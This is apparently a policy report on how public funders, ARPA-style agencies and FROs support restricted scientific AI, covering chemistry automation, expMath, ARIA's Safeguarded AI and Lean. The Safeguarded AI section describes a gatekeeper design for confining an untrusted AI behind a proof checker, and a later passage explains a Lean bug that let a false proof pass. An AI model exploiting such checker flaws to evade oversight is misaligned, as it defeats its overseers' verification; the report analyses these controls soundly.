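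*Autonomous, multiproperty-driven molecular discovery* (Koscher, Canty and colleagues, 2023) describes an MIT platform that used this kind of loop to design dye-like molecules with three target properties: the colour of light they absorb, how readily they dissolve in fats, and how well they resist damage from light and oxygen. One model proposed molecules, others predicted their properties, and ASKCOS planned how to make them. Robots then carried out the reactions and measured the products.

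In the first study, the platform made 294 previously unreported molecules over three rounds of design and testing. The second study used what the models had learned to find nine molecules that performed especially well. These experimental results go well beyond predicting answers already in a database, but a count of new molecules does not measure DARPA's target. Testing that would require chemists to look for equally good molecules without the platform and record how long it took.

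Dyes are also a favourable case. Jensen Lab's *Toward Autonomous Molecular Discovery* explains that the MIT team chose them partly because their properties are easy to measure. A robot can measure a dye's colour in moments, but it takes far more than a day to learn whether a drug is safe for long-term use. The team also had to add hand-written rules and further optimisation to compensate for weaknesses in the reaction conditions ASKCOS recommended.

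The platform is best seen as a later use of Make-It's software. Like that software, it is restricted by training, because its models handle structures, reactions and measurements. It has more autonomy than a planner that runs only when a chemist makes a request, since its closed loop selects the next experiments. It remains easy to oversee because it can run only a limited set of reactions and measurements, and people set its targets.

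### An AI co-author for mathematics

Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath), DARPA's newest programme in this group, takes a different approach to restriction. It aims to speed up pure mathematics by building an AI "co-author". DARPA's *Exponentiating Mathematics* page identifies two slow stages in a mathematician's work. One is breaking a hard problem into lemmas, smaller results that together prove the main theorem. The other is proving the lemmas and checking the proofs for gaps.

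A computer can check a proof if someone first translates it into a formal language. DARPA wants AI that can translate in both directions, propose lemmas, and prove them. Some teams will build these systems, and others will evaluate them on professional-level mathematics.

The programme runs for 36 months from January 2026, with an evaluation every six months, according to HigherGov (2025). NYU is one of 13 teams in the first group. Another team, at the University of California, Los Angeles, includes the mathematician Terence Tao and has a three-year, $5 million award, according to UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Team Awarded $5 Million DARPA Contract to Develop AI for Math* (2026). If every team received that much, the programme would cost $65 million, though the awards may vary widely.

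DARPA (2025) told applicants that it did not plan to reduce the number of teams partway through, and that tests with human mathematicians would be relevant for confirming that the AI was faster than people. Such tests are a better measure than a benchmark score because they compare the system with people doing the work it is meant to speed up. DARPA's programme page describes the goals and the opening event but does not yet report any results.

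DARPA also told applicants that they could use diverse families of AI systems, in reply to a question that mentioned the general-purpose model DeepSeek. A team could choose to train a model only on formal proofs, but that answer does not require it. A model that has learned human language is also better suited to translating between formal proofs and ordinary mathematical writing. As a programme, expMath is therefore restricted by use.

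This matters less for the proofs themselves, because a computer can formally verify them. But DARPA wants the AI to propose useful abstractions, and mathematicians have to judge whether a lemma is useful, because a proof checker cannot. A system that had learned what impresses mathematicians could propose lemmas that were correct and looked profound but were not useful.

### Data and instruments from FROs

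FROs have mostly worked on the measurements that scientific models learn from, rather than on the models themselves. Most of the published claims about these FROs come from their sponsor, Convergent Research. Outside AI developers have used the Lean FRO's proof software, but for the other FROs there is much more evidence of what they have released than of what others have done with it.

The Parallel Squared Technology Institute (PTI) works on proteomics, the measurement of many proteins at once. It aims to measure the proteins in single cells more accurately and at a hundredth of the cost. Marblestone and Gamick report that PTI can now run more than 27 times as many samples in parallel, with better quality.

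That measured gain reduces the total cost by less than 27-fold because it doesn't make preparation cheaper. Suppose a sample costs $100 to measure, of which $90 pays for instrument time and $10 for preparation. If 27 samples can share the time that one used to take, the instrument cost falls to about $3.30 per sample and the total to about $13.30, which is about 7.5 times cheaper. Even if instrument time were free, the total would fall only tenfold, so PTI would also have to make preparation much cheaper to reach its goal. The real split may be more favourable, but the same reasoning applies.

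E11 Bio also aims for a hundredfold reduction in the cost of mapping the brain's wiring. It has used its PRISM method to map part of a mouse's hippocampus, a region involved in memory. This shows that the labels, microscopy and software can work together on real tissue. Getting them to do so was the main reason for giving the problem to a single team. This small map does not show that the method is a hundred times cheaper, or that it would work on a whole brain. Andrew Payne, who leads E11 Bio, told MIT that the next stage for FROs was to prove they could build on their early progress and produce more datasets and tools.

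EvE Bio measures how approved drugs interact with receptors, the proteins through which cells respond to chemical signals. Many drugs affect receptors other than their intended target, which can cause side effects or suggest new uses. EvE Bio has released what Convergent describes as the largest public dataset of its kind. The dataset could help with the problem MIT had in Make-It, because a team that plans its own measurements can record the drugs and receptors that don't interact as well as those that do. Its value for AI will depend on whether models trained on it make better predictions about drugs that were not in the training data.

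Cultivarium has produced something closer to a finished scientific AI. Biologists cannot yet grow many microbes in the laboratory, and finding the right conditions can take a lot of trial and error. Cultivarium's software predicts a microbe's growth conditions from its genome, so it belongs with the tools restricted by training. The most convincing test would be for outside laboratories to use these predictions to grow microbes they previously could not.

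A second Cultivarium tool is less clear-cut. It records how scientists carry out laboratory techniques, so that others can copy small details that written instructions leave out. Experiments can fail over such details. But the recordings show people at work, and a model trained on them could pick up information about human behaviour. To preserve the restriction, a developer might have to convert each recording into a list of temperatures, volumes and timings, and train the model only on that.

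Marblestone told MIT that no other kind of organisation could have released the FROs' tools. The evidence does not support such a strong claim, because nobody has given other teams the same problems and budgets. ASKCOS is also a partial counterexample. A university group built it with agency funding, hired outside programmers to rebuild the software, and persuaded companies to support it as a shared resource. FROs may still be better suited to projects such as E11 Bio's, which combine new chemistry, instruments and software from the start.

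### Human biology without human minds

Biomedical projects are borderline cases of restricted scientific AI because they model something human. ARPA-H's CATALYST programme aims to predict whether drugs will be toxic. A model that does this has to represent parts of the human body, such as how the liver breaks down a drug, but it does not need to represent what patients believe or how they might respond to an argument. It can therefore qualify as restricted, and its knowledge of liver enzymes would not help it deceive its overseers.

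The boundary becomes less clear when a drug acts on the brain. EvE Bio's receptor data could help a model predict that a drug will bind to a receptor involved in mood, which is still a prediction about molecules. If developers added patients' descriptions of how the drug made them feel, the model would begin to learn about human experience, and it would learn more from doctors' notes.

Brain data can also provide such information. Forest Neurotech, another FRO, develops ultrasound devices that record and influence activity in the human brain. Marblestone and Gamick credit it with the first functional imaging of human brains using an ultrasound device built on a chip. A model that learned to predict a person's intentions from these scans would be a model of a human mind, even if its training data contained no human writing, whereas a model that used them to locate blood vessels would raise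 little concern.

Banning all human data would exclude useful and fairly safe medical models, but banning only human writing would let some mind-reading models through. A funder should consider both the data a model is trained on and what it predicts. A model trained on cell experiments to predict liver damage would pass. A model trained on patient records would need close review, even if it made the same prediction, because a model can learn more from its data than the task requires.

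### Which kind of project is most common

The table classifies the projects by what they have built or set out to build. Strategic Computing fits none of the three classes because it aimed at general machine intelligence.

| Project | Goal | Published result | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make-It | Automate chemical synthesis | Planning software that companies use and help to fund | Restricted by training |
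| Accelerated Molecular Discovery | Design molecules in months or weeks | No measured saving in time on DARPA's page | Mainly restricted by training |
| expMath | Build an AI co-author for mathematicians | None on DARPA's page | Restricted by use |
| Cultivarium | Grow and engineer any microbe | Software that predicts growth conditions, and a tool for recording techniques | Restricted by training; the recordings are an input |
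| PTI | Make single-cell protein measurement 100 times cheaper | More than 27 times as many samples in parallel | Input to AI |
| E11 Bio | Make brain mapping 100 times cheaper | Map of part of a mouse hippocampus | Input to AI |
| EvE Bio | Map how approved drugs affect human receptors | Large public dataset | Input to AI |
| Forest Neurotech | Record and influence human brain activity | Brain imaging with ultrasound on a chip | Input to AI, with data about people |

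Inputs to AI are the most common class, accounting for four of the eight projects and part of a fifth. This partly reflects the choice of cases, since FROs specialise in shared data and instruments. DARPA has also funded other work on automated discovery, and *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part II* (2020) lists three programmes besides the two on chemistry. The count describes only these eight projects, not everything the institutions have funded.

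Among the projects that built or plan to build an AI system, restriction by training is more common. But DARPA's stated reasons for its chemistry programmes are speed and military usefulness, not keeping AI ignorant of people. The restriction in the chemistry tools was a by-product of the technology available. When Make-It began in 2015, no general-purpose model could plan a synthesis, so a specialised model trained on reactions was the obvious choice. By the time expMath invited applications in 2025, general-purpose models had become useful for mathematics, and DARPA allowed teams to use them.

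## Can a multi-year programme keep pace with general-purpose AI?

DARPA could plan for general-purpose models from the start of expMath, but the United Kingdom's ARIA had to deal with them partway through a programme. Part of its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, set out in early 2024, was to fund new machine learning for safety-critical engineering. ARIA cancelled that part in late 2025 because the programme director expected frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, to gain the same abilities anyway.

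The Lean FRO, a nonprofit that develops software for checking mathematical proofs, had the opposite experience. Its software became much more useful as general-purpose AI improved. Much of the difference comes from what each was trying to build.

### The original plan for Safeguarded AI

A powerful AI might design an excellent controller for a power grid, but the grid's operators would struggle to tell whether it was safe. ARIA's plan was to make the AI prove its work, so that nobody had to trust it. The first call for proposals for the machine learning, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), describes an arrangement with three main parts:

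- A world-model describes one area of application mathematically. For a grid, it would cover the generators, the power lines, the demand for electricity and the uncertainty about each.
- A safety specification defines the unacceptable outcomes and how unlikely they have to be.
- A proof checker accepts a solution only if it comes with a valid proof that it meets the specification.

Human experts would write the world-model and the specification with help from AI assistants. A much more capable AI, confined to a secure facility, would then search for a controller and a proof. ARIA called this arrangement a "gatekeeper".

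The plan relied on the fact that checking a proof can be far easier than finding one. One kind of proof gives every possible state of the grid a danger score. Suppose that the score is never negative, that it is at least 1 in any blackout, and that under the proposed controller it never rises on average from one moment to the next. A standard theorem in probability then gives a limit on the risk:

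probability of ever reaching a blackout ≤ danger score of the starting state

If the grid starts with a score of 0.0001, the risk is at most 1 in 10,000. Finding a suitable score for a large grid could be extremely hard, and a neural network might have to learn it. The checker only has to confirm the three conditions, so it does not matter how the AI found the score or what it was trying to achieve. If the operators had set a limit of 1 in 100,000, the checker would reject this controller because, although the true risk might be lower, the proof would only show that it is at most 1 in 10,000.

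The guarantee depends on how accurate the world-model is. If the engineers forget to model a heatwave that disables several power lines at once, the grid can fail even though the proof is valid.

### What the £18 million was for

ARIA divided the programme into three technical areas. Technical Area 1 would build languages and software for writing world-models, specifications and proofs. Technical Area 2 would develop the machine learning, and Technical Area 3 would try out the results in fields such as energy, transport and healthcare. The main award for Technical Area 2 was £18 million, or 31% of the programme's budget, and would fund a single nonprofit from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. The nonprofit had to meet strict conditions on governance and security.

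The nonprofit would have started with a copy of a frontier model rather than training a scientific AI from scratch. It would have trained the copy further to help write world-models, reason consistently from them, find proofs of safety and train controllers. The call for the main award, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (ARIA, 2025), describes the intended products as "narrower AI applications" with mathematical guarantees. Only those products would have been specific to one domain. A grid controller that learned entirely from a world-model could have counted as restricted by training, but the model that produced it would have contained a great deal of knowledge about people.

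ARIA had anticipated rapid progress elsewhere, so it required applicants to measure how well off-the-shelf tools performed on each objective and to forecast how far their results would improve through their own work and through general advances in AI. The requirement was sensible because a team can report steady improvement while contributing little. For example, a team's system might go from solving 30% of test problems to 70% in two years, while an off-the-shelf model goes from 20% to 65%. The system would have gained 40 percentage points, but its lead would have shrunk from 10 points to 5.

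### The cancellation

ARIA set aside £1 million for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, and the deadline for the main award was 1 October 2025. Close to that date, the programme director, David Dalrymple, told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not choose none of the applicants. According to his account in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), the agency's chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed in a call soon afterwards.

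Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had also exceeded expectations. A dedicated team would add much less if many of the capabilities it was meant to develop were about to arrive "by default".

This forecast has held up very well for one of the team's tasks, finding proofs. In 2026 general-purpose AI wrote some of the largest computer-checked proofs ever produced. But mathematicians had already stated those theorems precisely, whereas an engineer's knowledge of a grid is partly informal and often incomplete. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence that general models can write reliable world-models.

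The speed of progress also led ARIA to change the rest of the programme. ARIA had thought that high-risk AI might never become openly available, but its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that frontier AI advanced faster than the agency had projected and disproved that hypothesis. Even a perfect gatekeeper would achieve less if anyone could use a powerful model without one. The original plan was also meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should reach users only through gatekeepers. Nora Ammann, who was the programme's technical specialist before replacing Dalrymple as director, now considers timely international agreement on this less likely.

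### Where the money went

Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that the £18 million went to Technical Area 1 to make its tools more ambitious and deliver them sooner. Dalrymple stayed on as a technical adviser. ARIA had a new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, a DARPA programme on software that is hard to hack.

The revised programme aims to let large groups of AI agents produce software and other designs that come with proofs. Existing proof software was made for people, so Ammann wants a system that many agents can use in parallel and that stores a theorem only after checking its proof. Other teams are working on ways for people to review specifications. As machines take over writing and checking proofs, more of the remaining risk lies in whether people have specified the right thing. According to ARIA's *Funded projects* page,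 the theory teams are meant to produce a single "dissertation-length" definition of the languages for this work.

ARIA had planned to pick two to four fields in July 2026 and build a full product for each. It dropped the funding call for that stage, let the existing projects finish and turned to cybersecurity. AI was making it much easier to find weaknesses in software, and Dalrymple expected results in information technology to come faster than in fields such as energy. There was also a precedent in HACMS, under which teams built formally verified software for vehicles, including a helicopter, and expert attackers could not break it. But formal verification took a lot of labour. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, or roughly one person-year for every 340 lines.

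The cybersecurity call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offered £20 million to teams that choose a new target every eight weeks instead of fixing targets for two years. In each eight-week sprint, a team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent team spends a week trying to break it, and the first team spends the last week choosing its next target with ARIA. A team that works from September 2026 to the end of November 2027 can complete about eight sprints. Each team has two to four people and can expect £2.5–3.5 million. ARIA estimated that computing would cost each team up to £200,000 per sprint, or up to £1.6 million over eight sprints, which is about half of a typical award. Much of that will probably pay for running general-purpose models.

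By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight projects under this call, including work on containing AI agents and on protecting code in Android devices. The funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* showed the call still open to applications in December, and it lists the old Technical Area 2 as cancelled.

Cancelling the award also removed the planned maintainer of the programme's software. Under the original schedule, the nonprofit would have taken over maintenance in August or September 2027. Ammann lists the upkeep of the open-source tools after the programme ends as an open question.

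### Was this a success for the ARPA model?

ARIA's decision can look like the ARPA model at its best. A programme director realised that a planned investment had lost much of its value, and the agency stopped it before awarding the money. ARIA had set aside £1 million for preparatory grants, so it risked about 5% of the £19 million it had intended for Technical Area 2. If it had made the award and stopped halfway through, it could have lost another £9 million. This was also a cheaper way to stop than ARPA-E's early terminations, which came after projects had begun. An ordinary grant would probably have continued, because the researcher holding it would have had little reason to give it up.

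A more pessimistic reading is that public funders cannot sustain a separate line of specialised AI. Dalrymple's reasoning would apply to any agency that wanted a capability the leading companies were also developing, often with far more money, so running the competition better would not have avoided the problem.

But Technical Area 2 would have built on a frontier model, so it was never a separate line of AI. Its cancellation is evidence against paying to train a general model further in skills that general models are rapidly acquiring. It is much weaker evidence about systems that learn only from scientific data. Public and academic institutions sustain many of those systems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, found that most AI models for science came from academic and government institutions, whereas companies dominated general-purpose AI.

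The evidence also comes only from ARIA, which has an interest in presenting the cancellation as decisive management. Dalrymple's prediction that no team would win might partly reflect how hard the competition was. Applicants had to design a new institution, recruit leading researchers, and find at least £3.6 million from other funders. If few teams could do all that, the award might have been cancelled even if AI had progressed more slowly.

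The first reading seems right about ARIA's management, and the second identifies a real danger for restricted scientific AI. A director who is free to follow the best technology will tend to move towards general-purpose models as they improve. A funder should want that if its goal is a safer power grid, but the same flexibility could end a project to build an AI that has never learned about people.

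The revised programme may help general-purpose models advance. Dalrymple expects frontier AI companies to use ARIA's open-source tools as training tasks, since a proof checker gives feedback that is hard for an AI to cheat. ARIA sees this as mutually beneficial, because models that are better at writing proofs would make the tools more valuable. But public money intended for safety would also strengthen the systems that advocates of a separate, restricted kind of AI want to replace with an alternative.

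### What the Lean FRO built

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people or AI systems write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check every step. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, the author has to state that an even number is twice some whole number, write the two numbers as 2*m* and 2*n*, and show that their sum is 2(*m* + *n*). A small part of the program called the kernel then confirms that each step follows from the axioms or from results it has already checked.

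Lean is the kind of checker that ARIA's original plan needed, and it lets people use a mathematical result from an AI they do not trust. It contains no learned model, so it is not itself an example of restricted scientific AI.

Adam Marblestone of Convergent Research told MIT that even mathematics had "a software engineering bottleneck". Making a proof assistant fast, reliable and easy to use takes years of engineering that produces few mathematical papers.

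The Lean FRO has relied on philanthropy. Alex Gerko, the founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, pledged $5 million to it, according to Renaissance Philanthropy, partly to improve how Lean works with ordinary mathematical language. He pledged another $5 million to Mathlib, a community-run library of mathematics already formalised in Lean. He wanted both humans and AI to be able to build on Lean, so changing technology was part of his reason for giving.

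General-purpose AI has since removed much of the labour that limited what people could do with Lean. Ammann recounts in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that the Lean FRO's team used a general-purpose AI, with no special training in theorem proving, to rewrite the widely used compression program zlib in Lean. They then proved that compressing a file and decompressing it always returns the original data. The team did not need to own or train a model for this. When any company releases a better model, Lean becomes more useful, but a model from ARIA's planned nonprofit would have become less useful.

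### Two very large proofs in 2026

In 2024 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, started a community project to formalise in Lean a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in the 1990s. Buzzard expected the project to take years. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Dozens of agents running on a general-purpose Anthropic model completed the proof in 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean. Humans sometimes suggested priorities, but Anthropic reports that they wrote no mathematics, and no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem.

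The model did not succeed on its own at first. The agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform built by researchers at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory involved, describes the platform's central idea as a shared tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. The agents used the tree to see which theorems they still needed and which they could reuse. The proof also built on Mathlib, which was less than a fifth of the proof's size.

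A company supplied the model, but the work also depended on an FRO's proof assistant, a community's library and a university's platform. The university's contribution was not fully independent, because Tianyi Peng, whose group built Prove2Me, also works at Anthropic and ran the project.

In October the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof, also in Lean, of the classification of finite simple groups, which identifies the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Some 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of code. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the work exposed a problem in one published argument, which they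 avoided by taking another route.

Both projects formalised theorems that people had already proved. AI companies also use Lean for new results. In September, 10,000 OpenAI agents proved that the equations describing fluid flow can break down, which resolved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Quanta Magazine reports that a formal check in Lean gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

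It is hard to say how much being an FRO contributed to Lean's success, because Lean also benefited from Mathlib's volunteers and from AI companies that needed a way to check their models' work. A well-funded university group might have done as well. But the case shows that a small organisation outside the leading companies can build something those companies come to depend on.

### Heavier use needs more upkeep

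Millions of lines of machine-written proof also make it more important that the checker is correct. In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits found a bug in Lean while using GPT-5.6, a general-purpose model, to review code. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains how the bug led to a false proof. When someone asked for a piece of text from an impossibly distant position, Lean's logical definition returned nothing, but its faster compiled version returned the whole text. Together, the two answers gave a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved.

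The bug was outside Lean's kernel. The false proof worked only if Lean's compiler was also trusted, and Lean lists that as an extra assumption when a user checks what a proof depends on. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's theorem relies on only Lean's three standard axioms, so it did not use this trick. Lean's developers merged the most urgent fix about three hours after the report and finished the rest within five days.

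That quick response depended on people being available to make the repair. An FRO is supposed to end after a few years, but a proof checker needs someone to maintain it for as long as people rely on it. AI systems will also probably get better at finding its weak points. Trail of Bits recommends more work on independent versions of the kernel, so that a single mistake is less likely to let a false proof through. ARIA's cybersecurity call includes proof software among the systems teams could try to verify.

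### How long an advantage lasts

ARIA's planned award would have lasted two years, ARPA-E projects usually run for two or three, expMath is due to last three, and FROs last three to seven. The delay before work starts can matter just as much as the length of the programme. ARIA published its original thesis in early 2024, and the machine learning team would have started in 2026. By the end of 2027 the basic plan would have been almost four years old.

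AI can change a lot during a multi-year programme. In its 2026 report, Stanford HAI said that AI had gone from silver to gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in a single year, but judged major open problems to be still well beyond current systems. OpenAI's result on fluid flow overturned that judgement later in 2026.

DARPA's expMath faces a similar problem. Before the programme's first year ended, companies were already translating mathematics into formal proofs and breaking large theorems into smaller ones on a huge scale, at least for theorems that people had already proved. DARPA can still direct its teams towards what remains difficult, such as proposing useful new abstractions. Its six-monthly evaluations give it a chance to do so, provided that it changes the tests.

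A simple calculation shows when it is worth specialising a general model:

lead at release = improvement from specialising ÷ yearly progress of general models − years the work takes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that further training raises a model's score by 12 points, that the work takes nine months, and that general models gain 12 points a year. The specialised model will be three months ahead of general models at release. If general models instead gain 24 points a year, the 12 points are worth only six months of progress, and the specialised model will be three months behind at release.

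A two-year project that never updated its starting model would have to add more than two years' worth of general progress to be ahead at the end. A team can avoid this by repeating its training on each new frontier model. Staying ahead then depends on how long each repetition takes, and a five-year programme could do it if each one took only a few weeks. But the team relies on a company to keep supplying models, and gives up restriction by training.

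A system that learns only from scientific data cannot catch up by switching to a newer general model, but it may not need to, because performance on its task may improve at a different rate. If nobody has measured how a certain family of proteins behaves, a general-purpose model will lack those measurements even with far more computing power. The specialised system's lead depends mostly on its data, and can last until someone else collects similar data or the general model gains access to the original data.

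### Specialised and general models on scientific tasks

The evidence from recent comparisons is mixed. Stanford HAI cites several cases in which specialised systems do very well:

| System | What it did | What it suggests about restriction by training |
|---|---|---|
| GPN-Star, a genomics model with 200 million parameters | Outperformed a model with 40 billion parameters | A small model can beat one 200 times larger |
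| MSAPairformer, a protein model with 111 million parameters | Outperformed the previous leading methods on a standard protein test | Strong results need not require a huge model |
| GPhyT, a physics model trained on simulations | Performed up to 29 times better than more specialised models | A model can be broad within physics without human writing |
| ClimateAgent, a system for climate research tasks | Scored 8.32 for quality, against 3.26 for GPT-5 | Little, because the design of the workflow may explain the difference |

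A model with fewer parameters (its adjustable numbers) is usually cheaper to train and run. The results for GPN-Star and MSAPairformer are therefore encouraging for an FRO or a university, which could afford a model of that size. But these results mostly compare specialised models with each other, so they do not show how well a general-purpose model would do.

GPhyT may be the most relevant example, because it also handled physics problems that were not in its training data. Its results suggest that a scientific AI can become more general by learning from more kinds of simulation, without human writing. Physics simulations are plentiful and fairly consistent, though, so this may be harder in other sciences.

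Only the ClimateAgent comparison, of the four, includes a general-purpose model, but it is weak evidence for restriction because a specialised agent can contain a general model. For example, ChemAgents, a robotic chemistry system, uses the general language model Llama. Good tools and instructions may explain much of such a system's advantage over a general model working without them.

On ChemBench, a set of more than 2,700 chemistry questions, the best general-purpose models scored higher than human chemists on average, although they struggled with some basic tasks. General-purpose models did much worse at long research tasks, scoring below 20% at reproducing whole astrophysics papers and about 17% on a set of real bioinformatics analyses. These results are for models from 2025 or earlier, and the bioinformatics score comes from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the results probably understate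 what general-purpose models could do by late 2026.

Overall, the comparisons favour specialised models for predicting measurable quantities, such as the effect of a mutation, from large scientific datasets. General models do better at work that involves reading papers, writing code and combining many steps. A funder would therefore take less risk with a restricted protein model than with a restricted research assistant.

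### Which products gain value

A funder can also choose products that become more useful as general models improve. The main candidates are data, instruments and checkers, because a better model's suggestions still have to be tested.

Stanford HAI describes a recurring gap between what AI can propose and what scientists can feasibly test. In drug discovery, for example, AI can propose many new molecules, but finding out whether they work still takes years of expensive clinical trials. Scientists are also unlikely to pay to test an AI's hypothesis unless they have good reason to expect a finding.

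In an invented example, a laboratory can test 50 molecules a year, and 4% of them work, so it finds two useful molecules. Software that proposes ten times as many candidates of the same quality adds nothing, because the laboratory cannot test them. Software that picks better candidates can help:

| | 50 tests a year | 100 tests a year |
|---|---|---|
| Current model, 4% of candidates work | 2 useful molecules | 4 useful molecules |
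| Better model, 8% of candidates work | 4 useful molecules | 8 useful molecules |

An instrument that doubles the number of tests yields two extra molecules a year with the current model and four with the better model. An FRO that spends five years building the instrument therefore benefits if someone else improves the model in the meantime.

This does not apply to every dataset or instrument. A dataset loses value if a simulation can produce the same information more cheaply, or if a newer instrument can measure it more accurately. The safest choice is probably to collect information that is scarce and hard to infer. In biology, for example, there is a great deal of data on DNA sequences but far less on how cells respond when someone changes a gene or adds a drug. Researchers are building "virtual cell" models to predict those responses, but they still need experiments to confirm the predictions.

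A checker such as Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but no similar program can confirm that a drug is safe. In engineering, a checker can only compare a design with a mathematical model of the world, and someone still has to test that model against reality. ARIA's focus on software makes sense partly because engineers can specify much of a program's behaviour exactly.

Open datasets and free proof checkers are a better investment for a slow-moving institution than a fine-tuned model, but they don't by themselves keep scientific AI separate from general-purpose AI, because the companies that build frontier models can use them as easily as anyone else. A funder who wants a system that has never learned about people would still have to pay someone to train it, and keep paying when a general model looked like the easier choice.

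## When do grants or national laboratories work better?

Datasets, instruments and checkers stay useful for a long time, but someone has to invent the methods behind them and maintain them for decades. ARPA-style agencies and FROs are poorly suited to both tasks because they depend on an end date and a goal that people can state in advance. Investigator grants are better for inventing methods, and national laboratories are an obvious candidate for long-term maintenance.

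### What freedom did for Howard Hughes investigators

The best evidence for leaving researchers alone comes from biomedicine. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared American life scientists who had appointments from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private charity, with others who had grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research. Pierre Azoulay later co-wrote the analysis of the ARPA model, so the case for freedom and much of the case for active managers come partly from the same economist.

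HHMI funds people rather than projects. At the time, it paid for five years, reviewed scientists leniently the first time, and gave those it dropped two more years of declining funding. A standard NIH grant paid for a specified project over a shorter period, and funding ended if the grant wasn't renewed.

HHMI picks scientists who are already very successful, so a raw comparison would be unfair. The economists compared 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They weighted the prize winners so that, as a group, they resembled the HHMI investigators before the appointment, then measured how each group's output changed afterwards. The HHMI investigators published about 39% more papers than expected from the comparison group, and about 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations.

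If HHMI had only given people the means to do more of the same work, both figures should have risen by about 39%. Instead, the number of top-1% papers rose by 96%, so the chance that any given paper reached the top 1% rose by roughly 40% (1.96 ÷ 1.39 ≈ 1.41).

The investigators also published 35% more "flops", papers with fewer citations than the author's least-cited earlier work after adjusting for age. Azoulay and his co-authors take this as a sign that the investigators were taking bigger risks, but it is fairly weak evidence because total output rose by about as much, so the share of flops hardly changed. After their appointments, the investigators' papers also used more new keywords and moved further from their earlier topics, which is better evidence of risk-taking.

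The study cannot rule out that HHMI's selectors spotted promise that no publication record shows. It also cannot separate the effect of freedom from the effects of the money and prestige that come with the appointment. Prestige alone probably explains little, because Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang found in 2014 that an HHMI appointment gave scientists' older papers only a small and brief boost in citations. Money is harder to rule out. The scientists studied were already among the best in their field, so the result is weak evidence of what an average laboratory would do with the same freedom.

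### Why tolerating failure can help

A scientist who would lose a laboratory after one unproductive period has good reason to avoid methods that risk one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scientist has two three-year periods ahead and a choice of two methods. The established method reliably gives one useful result per period, or two in all. A new method gives nothing in the first period but has a 30% chance of working and giving ten results in the second. If it fails, the scientist can return to the established method and still get one result in the second period.

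With a tolerant funder, the new method produces an average of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1, or 3.7 results. With a funder that closes any laboratory that has not proved its method after three years, the average falls to 3, which is still more than the two results from the established method. But trying the new method now carries a 70% chance of losing the laboratory, so most people would choose the established one and the funder would get two results. The strict rule does most of its harm by discouraging people from proposing riskier projects.

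This is consistent with the earlier case for go/no-go reviews, which save money when early results predict later ones. HHMI reviews people at long intervals, whereas an ARPA-style agency reviews projects often. An ARPA-style review can stop a project without ending the career of the person who ran it, because a university researcher who loses an ARPA project usually has other grants.

An ARPA-style agency also shifts the job of exploring from the researcher to the programme manager, who picks the area and spreads the risk across several teams. Azoulay and colleagues' paper on the ARPA model quotes a defence analyst who told Congress that the DARPA manager "is not told what to do". This freedom and the tolerance of failure resemble those of an HHMI appointment. Managers serve fixed terms, which makes them hard to hold to account but also frees them to take risks.

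The teams lose the right to change the research question, but they do not necessarily become more timid. Azoulay and colleagues cite Phech Colatat (2015), who found that MIT researchers with DARPA money were more likely to form new collaborations than those with money from other agencies. A manager who knows the people in a field can introduce researchers who would not otherwise have met.

One well-informed manager can explore a field faster than 50 separate laboratories when the field can agree on what progress would look like. Without that agreement, 50 people using their own judgment are more likely to recognise a good direction than one manager is. Restricted scientific AI has problems of both kinds. There is an agreed measure of success for predicting how strongly a molecule binds to a protein, but not for building a broad scientific reasoner without human writing, and nobody yet knows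 which line of work would produce one.

### Who supplied what for AlphaFold

A company built AlphaFold, the protein-structure system, but most of what the model needed came from outside that company. AlphaFold is still often cited as proof that a concentrated corporate team beats academic science.

| Ingredient | Who supplied it | When | Approximate scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured protein structures | Thousands of research groups, mostly with public money | From 1971 | 170,000 structures, worth about $17 billion |
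| The archive | Brookhaven National Laboratory, then a consortium led by Rutgers University, with partners in Europe and Japan | From 1971 | About $7 million a year for the US centre in the 2010s |
| A blind test | CASP, a contest run by academics | Every two years from 1994 | Dozens of unpublished structures per round |
| The model | DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company | 2016–2020 | A few dozen people, perhaps $50 million |
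| Public access to predictions | DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute | From 2021 | Over 200 million predicted structures |

The Protein Data Bank opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory with seven structures. Crystallographers submitted their results voluntarily at first, but journals and funders later made this a condition of publication or funding. The archive's American managers estimate that determining a structure costs about $100,000 on average, so the roughly 170,000 structures available to DeepMind would have cost about $17 billion.

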